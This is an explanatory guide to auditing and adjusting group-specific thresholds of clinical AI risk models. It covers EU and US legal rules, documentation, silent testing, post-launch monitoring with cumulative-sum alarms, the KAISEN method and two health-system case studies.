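EU law makes similar distinctions between race, sex and age. A 2000 directive bans race discrimination in health care. It has no general exception for direct discrimination with a good reason, but it allows countries to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage. Under a 2004 directive on sex discrimination, differences in health care that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, because the patients are not in comparable situations. No EU directive bans age discrimination in health care, but national laws may.

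### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess, a category that covers most diagnostic software. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

The developer of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Where appropriate, the developer must also tell the hospital how well the system works for particular groups. The hospital must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent staff to oversee it. As in the United States, no rule sets a maximum gap in recall between groups.

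These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both, so it is safer for its developer to plan for the earlier date. The later date may matter less than it seems, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules instead.

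### Auditing a model and deciding about a patient

An American hospital takes much less legal risk by measuring recall by race than by setting thresholds by race. Measuring recall does not directly affect any patient's care. US privacy rules let hospitals use patient records for quality assessment without asking each patient, and nothing in Section 1557 forbids calculating recall by race.

In Europe, even auditing a model's recall by patient group needs a legal basis. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law, gives special protection to data on health and on racial or ethnic origin. Sex and age are not specially protected, but an audit that links them to diagnoses still uses health data. The GDPR allows such use for certain purposes, including medical care, the management of health services and, where national or EU law provides for it, maintaining the quality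 and safety of care. Many European hospitals do not record ethnicity, so they cannot compare recall across ethnic groups.

The AI Act adds a narrow permission for developers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. In the 2024 text, the developer must meet all of these conditions:

- The use is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
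- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- Nobody passes the data to other organisations.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- The developer's records explain why the use was necessary.

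The Commission's proposal for the July 2026 amendment would have extended this permission to hospitals and to systems that are not high-risk. A hospital that wants to rely on the permission should check the amended text instead of the 2024 version.

An audit fits these conditions well because an analyst can measure recall in a secure database and then delete the data on race. A race-specific threshold is harder to reconcile with them, since the hospital would need every new patient's race for as long as it used the tool. Under the GDPR, the hospital would have to show that using race was necessary for patients' care, which would be hard if better data or a lower shared threshold would achieve much the same result.

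The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and does so more tightly when they use specially protected data. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a clinical flag if staff never look at the patients the software does not flag.

### When a new threshold changes a medical device

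In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which generally includes software that analyses medical images. Software that gives clinicians recommendations based on ordinary records may be exempt if the clinicians can review the reasons for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A sepsis alert that shows only a number would be unlikely to meet that condition.

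If the tool is a medical device, its threshold may be part of what the FDA authorised. A manufacturer needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Moving a threshold far enough to raise recall by 20 points seems likely to require one, since it also more than doubles false alarms in group B.

A manufacturer can make planned changes to a device without a new submission each time if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. According to FDA guidance, a plan can include changes that differ between hospitals, so a vendor could in principle get advance approval to adjust thresholds to local data. A hospital can't write such a plan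 for a vendor's device, but it can ask for one before signing a contract. FDA authorisation would not make a race-specific threshold lawful under Section 1557.

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital picks a threshold within the range that the vendor's instructions allow | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
| The vendor adds group thresholds under an approved plan | No new submission | Under the AI Act, no new assessment if the original one covered the change |
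| The vendor adds group thresholds without a plan | Probably a new submission | Probably a new review by the outside assessor |
| The hospital adds group thresholds that the instructions don't allow | The hospital may count as a remanufacturer | The hospital may take on the manufacturer's duties |

The last row carries the most risk for a hospital. The FDA defines a remanufacturer as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. Some hospitals receive only a score and apply the threshold in their own records software. This may leave the vendor's device unchanged, but the hospital is then using its own decision rule, which the vendor never tested and which might itself count as device software. Before changing anything, the hospital should get the vendor's position in writing and, if the answer is unclear, ask the FDA.

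OCR holds each organisation covered by Section 1557 responsible for its own compliance, whatever the developer's liability. One commenter asked for a safe harbour for hospitals that use a tool as intended, but the final rule does not include one. OCR also declined to adopt a standard that would make hospitals liable regardless of their efforts. A contract may make the vendor pay some of the costs, but it can't transfer the hospital's civil rights duties.

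### Documents a hospital should hold

The Section 1557 rules require written civil rights policies and three years of staff training records. A hospital with 15 or more employees must also name a coordinator and keep records of discrimination complaints for three years after resolving them. The decision-tool rule itself doesn't list any documents, but a hospital that has to prove reasonable efforts will need evidence. Before it adjusts a threshold, it should hold:

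- A list of its decision tools that shows which ones use race, sex, age or another protected trait, including any use in a threshold.
- The audit of recall in each group, with the number of cases, the confidence intervals and the definition of the outcome.
- A dated note of the alternatives it considered, such as a lower shared threshold or better data, and why each was or wasn't enough.
- The clinical evidence for any threshold that differs by sex or age.
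- Legal advice on the exact rule the hospital plans to use. Advice from before July 2026 on race-specific thresholds is out of date.
- The vendor's written answers on the model's inputs, the thresholds its instructions allow, the device's regulatory status and any change control plan.
- A signed record of who approved the threshold, with the old and new values and the date of the change.
- In the European Union, a data protection impact assessment and the legal basis for using group data, with separate entries for the audit and for decisions about patients.

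## Launching and monitoring the adjustment

An adjustment that works on old records can fail on live patients, and one that works at launch can stop working later. A hospital can guard against both by setting limits in advance, running the new thresholds silently on live patients, checking the workload with the staff who will act on the flags, launching, and measuring again, in that order. If a result crosses a limit, the hospital withdraws or refits the adjustment.

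### Setting limits in advance

People who have spent months on an adjustment will be tempted to accept a disappointing result, so the hospital should decide what it would reject before it has any live data. If it plans to lower group B's threshold to 0.12, its limits might be these:

| Measure | Before | Expected after | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall gap | 20 points | 0 | At most 5 points |
| Recall in A / B | 80% / 60% | 80% / 80% | At least 75% in each |
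| Accuracy | 85.0% | 83.2% | At least 81.6% |
| Flags per 10,000 patients | 2,020 | 2,276 | At most 2,500 |

Accuracy must stay at or above 96% of its original value, the rule Roy and colleagues use in KAISEN. This limit gives little protection when a condition is rare, since a model that flagged nobody would pass. The minimum recall matters more because raising A's threshold to 0.35 would pass the other three limits while missing 160 more cases. It would close the gap, improve accuracy and reduce the number of flags.

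Suppose the hospital sees its 10,000 patients in a year. Even a full year's data has too much sampling error to confirm that the recall gap is under 5 points. A workable rule is to investigate when the measured gap exceeds 5 points, and to act when its whole confidence interval is above 5 points.

### Running silently

In a silent run, the software scores live patients and records whom it would flag, but clinicians don't see the results. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys affected, and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data.

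A silent run has to last longer when the condition is rare or the outcome takes months to appear. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run of a length-of-stay model at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, that lasted six months and covered 1,052 admissions. In the invented hospital, group B would have about 100 cases in six months, enough to measure a recall of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. But during that time, the old threshold would miss about 20 of those cases that the new one would have caught. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how AI tools are put into service, found that methods for silent testing still vary and have no agreed standard.

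The hospital should also use the silent run to check that the adjustment helps the right group. *Fairness Theatre*, a non-clinical study, tested six adjustments on a research copy of an Ontario college's system for predicting which students will finish their programmes. Two of the adjustments treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, so they favoured international students, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of the two changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Among international students who did not finish, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, so more struggling students would have gone without help.

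A hospital should measure recall to find out which group the model serves worse, and never infer this from group size. In the Florida readmission audit, recall was higher for Black patients than for white patients, even though Black patients were the smaller group.

### Checking with the staff

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, clinicians choose the threshold from a table of options. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model that predicts death, where an alert might lead to a palliative care consultation. One threshold produces about 7 alerts a month and finds 19% of cases, while another produces about 49 and finds 75%. If the specialists can't respond to 49 alerts a month, the additional patients found at the higher recall may not get a consultation.

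With group thresholds, the table should also show where the extra flags will go. In the invented hospital, total flags rise by only 13%, but flags in group B rise from 300 to 556, or 85%. A clinic that serves mainly group B would have nearly twice as many patients to follow up, while a clinic with few group B patients might notice no change. Staff at the first clinic need to agree to the extra follow-up before launch, and they may need more appointments.

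### Showing the flag separately from the score

If the hospital closed the gap by shifting group B's scores, clinicians would overestimate the risk in B. Roy and colleagues note that in intensive care, predictions of death inform conversations with families about the goals of treatment. A score that overstated the risk for one group could therefore lead doctors to limit care for patients who would have survived.

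Some clinicians would learn about the shift and mentally subtract it, but others would not, so two doctors could draw different conclusions from the same score.

The hospital can avoid this by displaying the original score next to a separate flag with the recommended action, such as "Risk 14%: review today". The group threshold then affects only the flag. Staff may ask why the software flagged one patient at 14% but not another at 18%, and the hospital should give them a truthful answer during staff training. If staff need only the names of patients to see, the hospital can leave out the score. In one of the Toronto projects, for example, pharmacists receive a notice of which inpatients are at high risk of vomiting.

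The software should store the original score, the threshold and the flag for every patient, regardless of what it shows on screen. All three are needed to work out later whether a change in recall came from the model or from the threshold.

### Measuring again after launch

Once staff act on the flags, successful treatment distorts measured recall, and Yan and colleagues call correcting for this an open research question.

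One partial solution is to follow the patients who were not flagged, because a flag can't have changed their treatment. If the adjustment works as planned in the invented hospital, about 2.5% of unflagged patients in group A and 2.8% in group B will have the condition. A clear rise in group B would suggest that the model is missing more cases, although a rise in prevalence would have a similar effect. The hospital still has to find the cases among unflagged patients, which may mean testing a random sample of them.

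Monitoring should also record what happened after each flag. If staff follow up 90% of flags in group A but 60% in group B, the two groups will not get equal help even if recall is equal.

### Why thresholds go out of date

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that a change in prevalence alone does not affect recall. If the distribution of scores among sick patients in each group stays the same, and so does the distribution among healthy patients, then recall and false positive rates do not change at fixed thresholds. For example, if prevalence in group B doubles to 20%, recall stays at 80%, but flags in B rise from 556 to 672 and precision rises from 29% to 48%. The extra flags add to the workload, and the old scores now understate the risk.

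However, prevalence rarely changes without the mix of cases changing too. If prevalence rises in group B because a new test picks up 100 milder cases, and the model flags only 40 of them, recall falls from 80% to 67%.

Changes in coding or software can change recall even when the ranking of patients stays the same. Suppose an update lowers every score by 0.05. Patients in A are now flagged only if their score before the update was at least 0.25, and patients in B only if it was at least 0.17. Recall falls from 80% in both groups to 73% in A and 68% in B, a gap of 5 points. If the change affects only B, for instance because a clinic that serves mostly B starts recording a diagnosis under a different code, A stays at 80% and the gap is 12 points.

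*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery in American veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on nearly 1.6 million operations. The gaps between women and men in accuracy and false positive rate widened in all three original models. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell further for Black patients than for white patients.

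The researchers recalibrated the models for the whole population whenever calibration deteriorated, as is common practice. This narrowed some gaps between groups, widened others and left the rest unchanged. Six recalibrations of the readmission model restored its overall accuracy but pushed recall below its starting level, perhaps because the original threshold did not suit the new scores. A hospital should therefore check its group thresholds after every recalibration or software update.

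### KAISEN's audit and adjustment

KAISEN combines an audit, an adjustment and an alarm for later changes. Roy and colleagues divide it into five phases:

1. Split the patients into groups and mark those too small to test.
2. Measure ranking, calibration, recall and false positive rates in each group, and test whether the gaps could be due to chance.
3. Look for the cause of each gap.
4. Recalibrate the scores within each group, then set group thresholds.
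5. Monitor the gap after launch.

The tests used only synthetic patients, so the results show how the method behaves under controlled conditions but not whether it would help a real hospital. There were 16 artificial disease tasks, each run three times with 12,000 newly generated patients per run, for a total of 48 runs. The main comparison was between patients with different types of health insurance.

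The third phase is meant to distinguish a model that relies on misleading data from outcome labels that are wrong more often in one group. To test for the first problem, the software replaces the suspect data with values typical of a better-served group and measures how much the scores change. This diagnosis was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when the researchers had the software test the wrong data, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault. In 36 of them it reported no material disparity, which a hospital could easily mistake for a sign that nothing was wrong.

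In the fourth phase, Platt scaling first corrects the scores in each group. The software then searches for group thresholds that minimise the larger of the recall gap and the false positive rate gap, while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy.

| | Original model | After recalibration | After group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the larger gap | 50.9 points | 51.8 points | 22.4 points |
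| Runs in which the gap shrank | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Average calibration error | 6.4 points | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |

Recalibration improved the scores slightly but was as likely to widen the recall gap as to narrow it. Group thresholds, tested on patients not used to fit them, narrowed the gap every time, but the remaining 22 points is more than the gap that prompted the invented hospital to act. Some of that remaining gap may be chance, since the smallest insurance group had only about 39 cases on average. The published results don't include recall for each group, so the gap may have narrowed partly because recall fell in the groups where it had been higher.

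### How a cumulative-sum alarm works

A limit on each quarter's gap can miss a slow decline, because every result may be just inside the limit. A cumulative-sum alarm, usually called CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. KAISEN uses this formula:

new total = max(0, old total + current gap − usual gap − allowance)

The usual gap is the average over a stable period. The allowance is a small amount that the alarm ignores, so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The total can't fall below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a set level. Here the usual gap is 2 points, the allowance is 1 point and the alarm level is 10:

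| Quarter | Measured gap | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | +4 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | +5 | 12: alarm |

In the invented hospital, these settings would cause constant false alarms. With about 50 cases in group B each quarter, chance alone can move the measured gap by 12 points either way. The hospital would need a much higher alarm level or longer measurement periods, and either would delay detection. In the meantime, it can count flags weekly, since that doesn't require outcomes.

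Roy and colleagues tested their alarm by gradually making the model miss more cases among patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid. They measured the gap in successive batches of 1,200 patients. At the middle setting, the alarm detected the change in 40 of 48 runs, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. At a stricter setting, it raised 11 false alarms and detected the change in 38 runs.

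All 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of synthetic patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm level that suits one population may therefore work badly for another. A hospital should set the level using its own data from a stable period, and reset it if its patients change.

Using the first months after launch to define the usual gap can also hide an adjustment that never worked, because a large gap is then treated as normal and triggers no alarm. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* avoids this by adding up any excess over a fixed acceptable gap from the first day. In a simulation on mostly non-clinical data, this distinguished models that never met the limit from those that met it at first and later got worse. The same method would work for a recall gap.

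### Withdrawing or refitting

There is no agreed rule for when to stop using an adjusted model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists as an open question whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because its fairness has changed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in practice.

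The right response depends on which limit the hospital has crossed. If staff can't keep up with the flags, going back to the shared threshold quickly reduces their workload. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and the model was temporarily switched off. If the recall gap has reopened, refitting makes more sense, because going back would restore the original 20-point gap.

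Refitting from scratch is slow because the invented hospital would need a year to collect another 200 cases in group B. After a software update, the analyst can instead score the same patients with the old and new versions and find the new score that corresponds to an old score of 0.12. If the ranking of patients hasn't changed, that threshold flags the same patients as before, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Otherwise, the hospital needs new cases and another silent run.

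### Two accounts from practice

Two American health systems have described reviewing their thresholds out of concern about bias. Neither reports launching separate thresholds for patient groups.

The first account, *Predictive Models Help Plan for End-of-Life-Care with a Health Equity Lens* by Beane and Major, appeared on the website of Healthfirst, a New York health insurer. The model it describes belongs to New York University's health system and estimates, within minutes of admission, a patient's risk of dying within 60 days. A score that reaches a threshold prompts a conversation about the patient's wishes for care. Patients at one hospital site were less likely to reach the threshold because their records contained less data, either because they had less access to care or because they saw doctors elsewhere.

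The team considered setting a different threshold for each site rather than for each racial group. However, any correction would go out of date because outcomes and access to care were improving, and the same patient would get different treatment at different hospitals. The health system instead chose to develop "sibling" models for patients with different amounts of data. One of them, for newly registered patients, uses only the notes from the admission examination. This approach deals with the missing information directly, which a lower threshold would not. The account does not include recall figures from before or after the change.

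The second account comes from UC Davis Health in California, which developed a framework called BE-FAIR for finding and reducing bias in predictive models. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, applied it to a model that identifies patients at risk of an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay in the next 12 months. Staff review patients who score 60% or more and decide with their doctors whether to offer extra support. These are the results for unplanned hospital stays among 114,311 people:

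| Group | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| White | 39.2% | 20.1% |
| Hispanic | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 30.0% | 20.5% |

The scores were far above the real risks for everyone, because the team had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. But the scores understated the risk for Black and Hispanic patients relative to white patients. Black patients still had the highest recall. Equalising recall would have meant a higher threshold for Black patients than for white patients, whereas flagging both groups at the same actual risk would have meant a lower one.

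UC Davis Health (2025) announced that the team had identified the ideal threshold to reduce this underprediction. According to the research paper, the team kept its existing threshold, which it had originally chosen to match the capacity of its outreach staff. A threshold can't correct a score that is too low. UC Davis put the model into practice with one shared threshold, staff review, training, better data collection and repeated attempts to reach patients at different times. Gupta and colleagues say that keeping the threshold reduced potential bias for some groups, but they don't report recall at any other threshold for comparison.
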